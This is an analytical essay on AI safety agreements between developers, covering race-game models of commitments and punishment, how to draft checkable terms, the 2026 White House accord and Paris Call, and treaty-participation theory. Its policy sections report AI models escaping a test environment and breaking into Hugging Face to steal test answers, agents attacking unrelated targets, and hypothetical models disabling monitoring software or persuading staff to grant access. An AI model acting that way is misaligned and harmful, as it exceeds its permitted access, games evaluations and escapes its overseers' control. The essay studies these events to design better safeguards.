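When PS meets AU-out, there is no agreement, so both rush and get 0.38. AU-out also gets 0.38 against another AU-out developer, but two PS developers get 0.50 each. PS therefore prevails when two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones, which happens when *p*<sub>r</sub> is above 1 − 1/*s*. This condition holds throughout the dilemma zone. No punishment takes place, and AU-out loses because it never gets to race against a safe developer.

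Letting developers openly refuse to sign helps because a refusal warns their rivals of unsafe conduct before the race starts. In the base model, a developer that copied its rival's last move found out that the rival was unsafe only after the first round, when it had already lost the race.

Letting developers refuse openly also prevents over-regulation. When *p*<sub>r</sub> is below 1 − 1/*s*, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones, so AU-out prevails over PS. Punishment can't change this, even when it burdens the punisher little, because developers who play AU-out make no promise they could break. Nobody has to estimate the risk to decide whom to punish, but the developers' payoffs must reflect the true risk, or imitation will lead them to the wrong choice.

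Cheats are the harder problem. A cheat wins the whole prize against an AS-in developer, so AU-in prevails over AS-in at any risk below 0.78. Whether AU-in also prevails over PS depends on how much punishing reduces the punisher's own payoff. In the table, PS gets 0.50 against its own kind and nothing against a cheat, while the cheat gets 0.25 against PS and 0.38 against another cheat. The cheat does better overall, as it does at any risk below 0.60. If punishing reduces the punisher's payoff by only 0.3, PS gets 0.70 against a cheat, which gets nothing, and PS prevails at any risk.

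### What the simulations found

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers with *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5, *W* = 100 and *B* = 10,000. They compared punishment that set the punisher back less than its target (*s*<sub>α</sub> = 0.3, *s*<sub>β</sub> = 1) with punishment that set both back equally (both equal to 1). In both cases, AU-out prevailed in the innovation zone, PS in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and AS-out in the rest of the dilemma zone and the compliance zone.

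In the model without the option to commit, low-cost punishment made developers too careful in much of the innovation zone, while high-cost punishment left them unsafe in much of the dilemma zone. Adding commitments reduced both problems. The pattern was similar when developers imitated success ten times more strongly or weakly.

Some cheats survived when punishing others lowered the punisher's own payoff. The payoffs suggest that the strategies replace one another in a cycle. Cheats displace punishers when the risk is below 0.60. Open refusers can then replace cheats by chance, because the two earn the same against each other, and punishers can displace the refusers. Han and colleagues suggest that damaging a cheat's public reputation might be a more effective punishment.

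The success of AS-out at high risk is puzzling. Once everyone is AS-out, a lone rusher earns less than the others if the risk is above 0.67, so the population is hard to invade. But it is unclear from the payoffs how AS-out would displace PS, which rushes against it and wins the prize. In a variant in the paper's appendix, PS and AS-in prevail at high risk instead. Developers act safely in both versions, so the paper's main conclusion holds. It is less clear whether they would sign an agreement when the risk is very high.

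An institution can punish cheats instead, so the model no longer needs PS and no developer has to slow itself down. The results were similar. There was more unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone when the institution reduced a cheat's speed by 0.5 rather than 1. A cheat with a speed of 1.5 that loses 0.5 is still as fast as a safe developer.

### When breaches are hard to see

The model assumes that a signatory always discovers cheating after one round. Outsiders have found it much harder to tell whether AI companies have kept the promises they made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments. The average score for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 23%, and ten companies scored zero. The study recommends making future commitments clearly defined and publicly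 verifiable. These promises were made to a government and carried no punishment of the kind in the model, but the difficulty of checking them would still affect an agreement among developers.

To add imperfect detection to the model, suppose that a punisher discovers cheating after the first round with probability *q*, and otherwise never does. With cheap punishment, PS prevails over AU-in when 0.5 + 0.7*q* is greater than (1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>)(2.25 − 1.5*q*). This requires *q* to be above 43% at a disaster risk *p*<sub>r</sub> of 0.5, and above 59% at the bottom of the dilemma zone, where cheating is most tempting. With costly punishment, PS does not prevail at risks below 0.60, even if detection is certain.

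Detection also has to come early. If a punisher who loses little by punishing takes more than about 36 rounds to notice the cheating, the cheat's lead is too large to overcome. An undetected cheat finishes in 67 rounds, so this limit falls a little over halfway through the race. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar limit at moderate levels of danger, where two firms can keep to a safe pace only if each sees the other's progress soon enough.

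The result about open refusers still holds, because refusals are public and need no detection. But if cheating is hard to detect, a developer that wants to rush has no reason to refuse openly, because it can sign and then race against rivals who have promised to be careful. Poor detection therefore also makes a signature less informative about whether the signer will be careful.

There is some evidence that a competitor's early choices can help predict its later behavior. In the race experiment of Fernández Domingos and Han, people who played UNSAFE in the first round were more likely to do so later, although the relationship was only marginally significant in the fullest analysis. Those people were choosing how to act, however, and a promise is easier to make than an action is to take. The commitment model also leaves out the pressure of falling behind, because in the model a developer who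 intends to keep its promise never changes its mind during the race.

### More than two developers

Han and colleagues model agreements between pairs, and expect the same broad conclusions for larger groups. A simple extension supports this expectation, at least for refusers. Suppose that *N* developers are in a race and a single refusal cancels the agreement for everyone. If all sign and are safe, each gets 1/*N*. If anyone refuses, all rush and each gets (1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>)*s*/*N*. Signing is therefore the better strategy when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, however many developers there are. Without an agreement, ten developers would choose to be safe only if the risk exceeded 0.98.

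The drawback is that a single refusal can block the agreement. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of refusing, two developers reach an agreement 81% of the time, but ten do so only 35% of the time. Requiring fewer developers to sign would make an agreement more likely, but signatories would then be competing carefully against rivals who rush.

*Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (Flores and Han, 2024) studies thresholds of this kind in a different game. Players on a grid form groups of five and choose whether to pay into a common fund. The fund grows by a fixed factor, and all five share it equally, whether they paid or not. Before playing, they can sign a commitment to pay, which takes effect only if enough of the group signs.

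Without rewards or punishments, the threshold made little difference unless it was three. When signatories who failed to contribute were fined, cooperation was highest if the threshold was four or five and the fine was large. A high threshold favours signing, even by players who intend to cheat and can then be fined, while a low one favours players who stay out and benefit from what the signatories contribute. When fines were small, intermediate thresholds were better at sustaining some cooperation in difficult conditions. Rewards for keeping the commitment produced a lot of cooperation at any threshold.

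A player who stays out of the fund still gets only an equal share, while a developer who rushes past careful rivals in an AI race can take the whole prize. Using these results to choose the number of signatories for an AI agreement would therefore be risky. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, lists the combined effect of incentives and commitments on networks of developers as an open question.

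### Paying developers to sign and comply

Punishing only signatories can discourage developers from signing. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2021) examines this in a single-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. An institution has a budget of *u* per player to reward signatories who cooperate or punish those who defect. Each pair that signs shares a joining cost of ε.

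The strategy that does best resembles AS-in. It signs, cooperates if its partner has signed too, and defects otherwise. When the budget is above 1, punishment allows this strategy to prevail over all its uncooperative rivals if ε is below 2, however large the budget. Rewards allow it to prevail if ε is below 2(*u* + 1), which is 6 when the budget is 2. The limits differ because players who never sign can't be fined, but a reward makes signing more attractive than staying out.

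Paying part of the budget to everyone who signs increases cooperation further, especially when the institution uses the rest for punishment. The higher the cost of joining, the larger this part should be. But if it is too large, players sign to collect the payment and then defect, because the institution has too little left to make them comply.

Rewards look better here than they did in the AI race, probably because an institution pays for them. In the race, a developer that rewards a rival slows itself down and helps the rival win. An institution that is not competing avoids this problem but needs money to fund the rewards. Han assumes that a reward costs the institution as much as a punishment of the same size, but notes that rewards may cost more when most players comply, since the institution then has to pay nearly everyone.

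*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) applies the same idea to two firms choosing between a more profitable technology and a less profitable one. The firms do better if they choose different technologies, and an agreement obliges the firm with the more profitable one to compensate the other. When the more profitable technology had only a small advantage, rewards produced up to 31 percentage points more coordination than punishment. Punishment was most effective when about 60% of the budget went to persuading firms to join. When the advantage was larger, punishment sometimes did slightly better than rewards. The model is closer to dividing up a market than to agreeing on safety, but its results suggest that the best way to divide a budget depends on what the firms stand to gain.

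### When the disaster is shared

In the commitment model, an unsafe developer risks only its own earnings. The same is true of an unsafe company in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which extends the race experiment to more than two companies and has language models play it. In reality, a developer that refuses to sign an AI safety agreement could put everyone at risk.

Suppose again that, if anyone rushes, a disaster occurs with probability *p*<sub>r</sub> and both developers lose an extra *L*. PS and AU-out still get the same payoff when they meet, because both rush and suffer the loss. PS therefore still prevails whenever safety is better for the two developers, so signing works throughout the dilemma zone, even though the zone has moved to lower risks. At risks below that zone, developers prefer to refuse and rush, so signing does not protect the public.

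If a disaster would harm every developer, the signatories' main threat also becomes more dangerous. They deter refusal by threatening to rush if a rival won't sign, but a second careless developer may add to the risk. If each unsafe developer has its own independent chance of causing the disaster, a signatory facing an unsafe refuser gains from rushing only when *p*<sub>r</sub>*L* is below *s*/2. At a risk of 50%, a signatory that stood to lose more than 1.5 times the value of the prize would rather stay safe. A refuser that expected the same risk and losses would not want to rush either. But a refuser that thought the danger was exaggerated could rush, knowing that the signatory would not follow.

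Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a permanent race can keep two firms at a safe pace when a disaster would end both firms' profits. In their model, each firm keeps to the safe pace as long as both always have, and races forever if either breaks away. If the danger stays low enough for racing to be a believable response, this strategy sustains the safe pace exactly when both firms prefer that pace to a permanent race.

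*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is less optimistic about restraint once a race is under way, and proposes changing the payoffs directly. In its two-player model, a developer has no incentive to deploy too early if it is personally liable for twice the loss that each player would suffer, or if the loser gets a large enough share of the prize. Nobody could collect damages after a disaster that destroyed the courts, but the paper argues that liability would still deter a developer, who can't know beforehand that a failure would be too large for anyone to survive and sue. Han and colleagues prefer safety commitments to prize-sharing, arguing that commitments could be enforced through ordinary contracts without much new legal machinery. The contracts would need terms precise enough for a court to recognise a breach.

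## What the parties promise

Neither a court nor a rival can check a promise to "be safe" or to "test our models thoroughly". A checkable term has to specify which developers and models it covers, what the developers must do, by when, and what evidence would show that they had failed. For example, a developer could promise, "Before releasing any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, we will have an outside laboratory run these six tests and publish the scores." People could still argue about whether those are the right tests.

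Precautions vary in kind and degree, so whoever drafts an agreement has to decide which conduct counts as safe. The race models leave out this decision because they class every precaution as either SAFE or UNSAFE. Drafters can prescribe procedures, set thresholds, ban particular uses, limit the rate of progress, or require a pause after a particular finding. Most proposals combine several of these.

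### Procedures

The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 consists almost entirely of procedures. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, meaning how far it behaves as its developer intended. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, during both training and deployment.
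2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

A company breaches a procedural promise if it lacks the team, auditor or committee the promise requires. Outsiders can check this fairly easily, since a company can name its auditor and the auditor can confirm the appointment. Procedural promises also go out of date slowly, because a board committee is as useful for the next model as for the current one.

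A company can follow every step these promises require and still build a dangerous model. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so a weak control would pass if it worked as designed.

### Thresholds

A threshold makes a duty depend on a measurement. The easiest quantity to measure is compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run a model). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens, would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, just above the 10<sup>26</sup> at which SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, starts to apply. The same model trained on 30 trillion tokens would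 take about 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just below the threshold.

A developer breaches a compute threshold by exceeding it without doing what the agreement requires for larger models. Its own records would show this, as would its chip purchases and electricity bills, though less precisely. But compute thresholds go out of date quickly. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, matching a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations will take only an eighth as many after three years. Meanwhile, a growing number of harmless models exceed the threshold as chips get cheaper.

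Capability thresholds measure the danger more directly. An agreement might require extra safeguards for any model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws without help, whatever its size. Such a threshold stays relevant for longer, but only someone with access to the model can check whether the model crosses it. Even then, a low score may mean either that the model is weak or that the testers did not bring out its full abilities.

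The two kinds of threshold work better together. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a law under which a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three risks. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks. The compute threshold is an easy way to select which models to test, and what happens to those models depends on the test results. An agreement could use the same design, but the parties would have to choose someone other than a government to make the final decision.

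### Bans on particular uses

Developers can also promise that nobody will use their models for certain purposes, such as making biological weapons. These bans go out of date slowly because they describe a harm rather than a technology. They are also easy to accept, since few developers want to do what they forbid.

However, breaches are hard to detect. A state could use a model for weapons research in a closed laboratory, and a company's customers use its models in private conversations. It is also unclear what a company is agreeing to when it promises not to let users do something. If one user tricking the model counts as a breach, every company will probably be in breach, but if reasonable efforts are enough, almost none will be. A promise that can be checked would set a standard for the safeguards, for example that a team of hired experts must fail to get a working recipe out of the model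 in 200 hours.

### Limits on the rate of progress

A speed limit on AI development is the hardest term to write because there is no agreed way to measure speed. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi's collection of online discussion, one supporter of slowing down admits to having no idea how to measure it. Parties could cap the yearly growth in training compute, but better methods would still let capabilities grow quickly. They could cap the yearly gain on a scale of capabilities, but developers can't know exactly how capable a model will be until they have trained it, so they could breach the cap by accident.

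In late November 2026, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training any new model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Häggström (2026) quotes the clause in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and attacks it as far too weak.

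The old model can continue the research during such a wait, so the delay depends on how much faster the new model would do it. If the new model is *k* times as fast, a wait of *w* days delays the next model by *w*(1 − 1/*k*) days. The table gives the delay for Anthropic's 14 days and for the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

| Length of wait | New model 1.5 times as fast | Twice as fast | Four times as fast |
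|---|---|---|---|
| **14 days** | 5 days | 7 days | 11 days |
| **60 days** | 20 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| **90 days** | 30 days | 45 days | 68 days |

These figures assume that the speed of the model is what limits the research. If researchers are mostly waiting for chips to run their experiments, the delays will be shorter.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, supposes that self-improvement would run through six more generations of Anthropic's models. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, but going by the table, the real delay would be about half that if each model were twice as fast as the last. Anthropic called the wait a first small step and an experiment. Parekh reports that Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks. That delay probably slows the company more than the wait does.

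The wording is also ambiguous. Developers train models in several stages, so if the 14 days began after the first stage, they could run out before the model was finished. Some safety research also improves capabilities, so it is hard to decide what the research is "aimed at". Only someone with access to the company's internal records could tell whether it had kept the promise. On the other hand, a fixed wait has more effect as progress speeds up. A 7-day delay lengthens a 90-day development cycle by 8% and a 30-day cycle by 23%.

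The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), suggests a different rule, under which the developer with the top-ranked model should not use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should have access to it. Howard thinks this would by definition stop the frontier from advancing, but the runner-up could use the leader's model to overtake the leader, and the new leader's rivals could then do the same. Developers would also have a reason to keep their best models off the rankings. Howard offers the rule as a challenge to people who want a slowdown, and would prefer to open up AI self-improvement to everyone.

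### Pauses triggered by a finding

Some developers have promised to stop if they find a model too dangerous. OpenAI's safety policy commits it to halt development if a model reaches the "critical" tier of risk, and not to resume until its safeguards have improved. Several outside experts thought OpenAI might have crossed this threshold in July 2026, when models that had escaped its test environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had not confirmed this by the end of the month, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

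In this case, a company has to pause only if it makes the finding itself, which gives it a reason not to investigate thoroughly. An agreement could instead assign the finding to an outside body. It could also list events, such as a break-in by a model, that start a pause automatically unless the outside body decides otherwise. Outsiders can often see such events, which remain relevant as models improve, whereas a test score can become obsolete in months.

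The agreement also has to say when the pause ends. A pause that lasts "until we have better controls" allows a developer to restart after almost any improvement. A fixed length, such as 60 days, is easy to check but may be too short to solve the problem or longer than necessary.

### From the July statement to the Paris Call

The discussion that led to the 2026 texts began with AI self-improvement. In June, Anthropic published research arguing that its models already wrote most of the code added to its own software, and that the world had no way to deliberately slow this process if it kept accelerating. Scientific American reported that the company planned to spend the following months meeting governments, researchers and rivals to find out whether a coordinated slowdown was practical. Sceptics suspected that the company's motives were commercial.

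The Hugging Face break-in followed in July. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, and more than 1,200 had signed it by the next day. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, so that developers could slow down if they needed to. It did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Nolan describes its language as careful and slightly vague.

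Amodei published a fuller proposal on 12 September, arguing that two developments had made a slower pace necessary. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a group of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task in the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei feared that a more capable group might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

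The proposal's first step is for companies to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who would see a company's training as well as its finished models. Anthropic pledged to admit them whatever its rivals do. Next, companies in democratic countries would adopt common standards and limits on progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei was asking companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm it, not to stop training models.

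The heads of rival companies responded within hours. Berkowitz reports that Elon Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m., though Hassabis said the details needed work. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Altman said OpenAI would also bring in embedded evaluators and didn't need a new law or an antitrust exemption to start work on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

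The accord came 17 days after the essay. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. It includes outside evaluators, but none of its four layers limits the pace of development, which had been the point of the essay. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start". Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

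On 9 November, a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. Three weeks later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The speed limit, first proposed as an agreement between companies, was now proposed as a law. Anthropic's 14-day wait served as a pledge in the meantime.

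### What the four texts contain

The accord and the Paris Call had two main predecessors. Seven companies made the first set of commitments to the White House in July 2023, and others joined later. Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

| Text | Main duties | Deadline | Checker | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White House, 2023** | Test models before release, protect unreleased model weights, share information about risks, report what models can and cannot do | None; to last until the law covers the same matters | Mostly the companies, with some outside testers | None |
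| **Seoul, 2024** | Publish a safety framework that defines intolerable risks; do not develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be kept below that level | The next summit, in France in February 2025, for publishing the framework | The companies, with outsiders "as appropriate" | None |
| **White House accord, 2026** | Set up four layers of controls and audits; meet regularly to update standards | None | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | None |
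| **Paris Call, 2026** | Disclose capabilities and risks, build shutdown mechanisms, work towards common evaluations and incident reporting | None | National authorities, and independent evaluators "where appropriate" | None |

A promise without a deadline is hard to break, because a company can always say it is still working on it. Only the Seoul commitments set a deadline, and it applies to publishing a document. They also contain the strongest duty of the four, a duty not to develop a model at all if its risks can't be kept within limits. But each company sets its own limits, so two companies could keep the same promise while accepting very different risks.

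*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump described it as morally binding, and its signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

It is also doubtful whether the accord is an agreement in the full sense, where each party's promise depends on the others'. Its opening principle is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The companies committed to the controls whether or not the law required them, and nothing in the reported terms releases one company if another cheats. Their only joint duty is to meet. In the commitment model described earlier, developers sign because refusing would make their rivals rush too, but refusing to join a set of parallel pledges has no such effect.

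Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) covers more ground in weaker language, and the strength of its wording varies widely. Developers "commit" to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, but only "acknowledge" the danger of people removing the safeguards from models that anyone can download. The signatories also recognise the value of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help them share information about serious incidents.

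Even the firmer duties have gaps. Developers promise to support independent evaluation where it is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and consistent with existing practices, so a developer that currently admits no evaluators could argue that it has nothing to change. Developers also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this requires little of them in a country whose authorities have done neither.

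The easiest part of the Call to check is the duty to build mechanisms that can shut down a model, including during training and internal use. An inspector could order a shutdown without warning and time it. Because the duty applies before release, it would also have covered the Hugging Face break-in, where one of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Call contains no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it has no means of enforcement. Published lists of its signatories differ. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies, while Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has nine of each. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

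### Amodei's ladder of international terms

In the September essay, Amodei ranked possible agreements between governments by how hard they would be to reach. ABC News describes three levels:

- The most feasible is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons or allowing users to do so.
- Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, is harder. The tests would cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats.
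- A "speed limit" on AI that can develop better versions of itself is harder still.

The order is consistent with the race models. A ban on biological weapons hardly slows a developer, so it is easy to accept but does little to reduce the pressure to rush. Testing costs money and causes some delay. A speed limit directly restricts how fast developers can move.

Amodei defends the speed limit by arguing that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage and could make everyone much safer. This is plausible if everyone complies, since a limit that slows all parties equally leaves them in the same order. But a stricter limit makes cheating more rewarding. A cheat moves twice as fast as its rivals if the limit is half of full speed, and three times as fast if it is a third. In the simplified race between two developers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes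 an assurance game at a disaster risk of 0.67 when rushing is 1.5 times as fast as being careful, 0.75 when it is twice as fast and 0.83 when it is three times as fast. Parties to a stricter limit therefore have to rely more on penalties.

The ladder matters mainly because an agreement among companies in democratic countries alone can achieve only a limited slowdown. Amodei thinks these companies can slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese developers, because a larger slowdown would let those developers overtake them.

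Amodei compares the speed limit with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. The comparison is helpful, but it makes the speed limit look easier to verify than it is. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but satellites cannot measure how quickly an AI system is improving its successor. The agreement also did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries went on to add more.

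### Precise terms or flexible ones?

The main argument for precise terms is that parties can't punish a breach if they can't agree that it happened. In the earlier example, where punishing did little harm to the punisher and the disaster risk was 0.5, punishers needed more than a 43% chance of discovering a cheat. Suppose a rival has an 80% chance of noticing suspicious conduct. If the term is so vague that only half of these cases clearly count as breaches, the effective chance is 40%, which is too low. If the term is clear enough to settle 95% of them, the chance rises to 76%. Better drafting can therefore partly substitute for better monitoring, and it costs much less.

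Precise terms also protect honest parties. A developer that misreads a vague promise may break it without meaning to, and a suspicious rival may treat an innocent act as cheating and rush its own development.

The argument for flexible promises is that drafters know too little to write detailed ones. Amodei makes this argument about the laws of 2023 and 2024. It was already clear that AI might one day escape control or help people make biological weapons, but it was not clear what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Detailed rules could have imposed pointless work while missing the most important risks, so Anthropic supported transparency rules first. By 2026, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding tests.

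Precise terms also encourage developers to meet the letter of a rule while avoiding its purpose, as when a developer trims its training data to stay just below a compute threshold. Vague terms are also easier to sign. Six companies probably could not have agreed on the length of a waiting period in the 17 days between Amodei's essay and the accord. But vague terms don't always attract signatures. Google and Meta signed the accord in September but not the Paris Call, which is hardly more demanding.

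One compromise is to fix the duties in the main text and put the numbers in an annex that the parties revise every few months. They could do this at the regular meetings promised in the accord. The agreement also needs a rule for what happens if the parties fail to agree on new numbers. If the old numbers lapse, a party that wants weaker rules only has to stall, whereas it has a reason to negotiate if they stay in force or tighten automatically.

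### Rewriting one clause

The vaguest promise in the accord is probably the one about break-ins. Companies must make sure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The word "unintended" makes a breach hard to prove, because a rival would have to show what the developer had intended. The models that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were taking a test in which OpenAI wanted them to hack, but it did not want them to break into Hugging Face to steal the answers.

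A checkable version could read as follows, with numbers chosen only as an illustration.

If a model gains access to a computer that its developer does not own, without the owner's written permission, the developer will:

1. disconnect the model from the internet within one hour of learning about it;
2. inform the owner and every other party to the agreement within 72 hours;
3. keep the model disconnected until an assessor named in the agreement confirms in writing that it can no longer get in the same way.

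Compliance can be checked because every duty has a deadline or a document attached, such as written permission. The owner of a computer that was broken into can also act as a witness. Hugging Face, for example, detected and contained an intrusion by itself and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own tests.

The same episode shows that the clause gives more time to a developer that doesn't watch its models, because the time limit runs from when the developer learns of the break-in. The parties could fix this by requiring developers to record every outside connection and search the records each day, but that would make the clause longer and compliance more expensive.

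No repair would fully preserve the original promise. The accord forbids break-ins, while the new clause governs only what happens afterwards, so a developer could have one every month and still comply. A limit of, say, two a year would restore some pressure to prevent break-ins, but it would also give developers a reason to hide a third. The new clause does not cover a model that tampers with its own developer's systems, for example to switch off the software that monitors it, and may not cover a model that persuades an employee to give it written permission. The same requirements apply to a harmless login and an attack on a hospital.

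The parties could keep the original sentence beside the new clause and attach penalties only to the new clause. The assessor could then still object to conduct the drafters had not foreseen, and the parties could add that conduct to the list at their next meeting.

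## Getting every competitor to join

Even a well-drafted agreement binds only the developers who sign it. Environmental treaties have the same weakness, because no authority can force a sovereign country to join one. Economists have modeled how many countries will join anyway for three decades, and their work is a useful starting point for AI agreements.

### Barrett's theory of self-enforcing treaties

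*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, by the economist Scott Barrett (1994), found that treaties no third party can enforce often achieve little. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives the simplest version of the argument.

Suppose ten countries share a pollution problem. A country that cuts its pollution loses 5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 2. If all ten cut, each gains a net 15. But whatever the others do, each country is 3 better off not cutting, because it would lose 5 and get only 2 back from its own cut.

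Members of a treaty choose their actions jointly, so they also count the benefits they give one another.

| Members who act | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 15 | no outsiders |

Two members would lose by acting, so a coalition needs at least three members to gain. None of the three leaves, because the remaining two would then stop acting and the leaver would get 0 instead of 1. A fourth country stays out because it gets 6 outside the coalition and would get only 3 inside. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) calls such a treaty internally stable, since no member gains by leaving, and externally stable, since no outsider gains by joining. With three members, the ten countries together get 45 out of a possible 150.

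In general, the number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Here that ratio is 5/2, so three countries join. Large coalitions therefore form when there is little to gain. If the benefit were 0.6 instead of 2, nine of the ten countries would join, but each country would gain only 1 from full cooperation.

Barrett assumes in this version that countries always keep the promises they sign, but the coalition still stops at three because outsiders free ride. He adds that a threat strong enough to stop a member from leaving will also stop it from cheating, because a member can do no more harm by cheating than by leaving. That is less reassuring for AI, where cheating, unlike leaving, may be hidden. Harstad (2024) points out in *On International Cooperation* that a cheat can expect the others to keep their promises until they notice.

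Real treaties are often much larger than these models predict. Harstad derives a limit of three members from a different model, in which members cut emissions more deeply as the coalition grows. Yet nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement on climate change. One explanation is that undemanding treaties attract more members. Another is that when a country is missing, the others may sign only a short deal while they wait for it to return. Short deals discourage investment in green technology, which hurts the absent country too and gives it a reason to join.

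### What a race changes

In Barrett's example, the three members still gain 1 each while seven outsiders free-ride. But in a race for a large prize, three careful developers get almost nothing if an equally capable fourth rushes, so a coalition benefits its members only if it includes every developer who could win.

A partial agreement is therefore much less useful than in Barrett's example. But staying out is also less attractive, because one developer's refusal may make the others rush too.

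A developer that slows down alone achieves little, according to the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). In the model, three laboratories compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe during a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they all follow a rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down too, but not as much.

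These numbers are an illustration rather than a prediction. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the reward for speed at whatever level makes the laboratories race that fast. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on these assumptions. The direction of the result is more credible, since each laboratory gains the reward for speeding up but bears only part of the added danger.

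### Ways to draw in the rest

A developer can avoid the disadvantage of being careful alone by promising to be careful only if enough others are. *Earth stewardship* describes how this could work for climate change. If each country preferred to act once a majority had committed to acting, the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination problem, like the assurance game. But the promise has to be binding. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* considers countries that promise to match part of one another's emissions cuts. If they can take the promise back, it is "cheap talk" and they pollute as much as before.

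Many treaties contain a minimum-participation clause, under which nothing takes effect until a set number of countries have joined. In Barrett's example, a clause requiring all ten countries may not get them all to join, because the signatories could rewrite it. If nine had signed and the tenth refused, the nine would get 13 each by going ahead without it, so they would be tempted to change the clause. The tenth can foresee this and hold out for a free ride worth 18, even though it would lose 15 by refusing if the clause held.

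The same clause is more believable in a race, because nine careful developers would gain little by going ahead with the agreement while another rushed. As before, the threat is weaker if a disaster would harm everyone. The drafters also have to decide who counts as "all". Naming today's leading companies would leave out any new one, and requiring every developer in the world to sign would make the condition impossible to meet. The drafters could require the signature of every developer whose best model is within, say, six months of the frontier.

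Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than their clause requires. He infers that the clause usually helps willing countries coordinate and does little to deter free riders.

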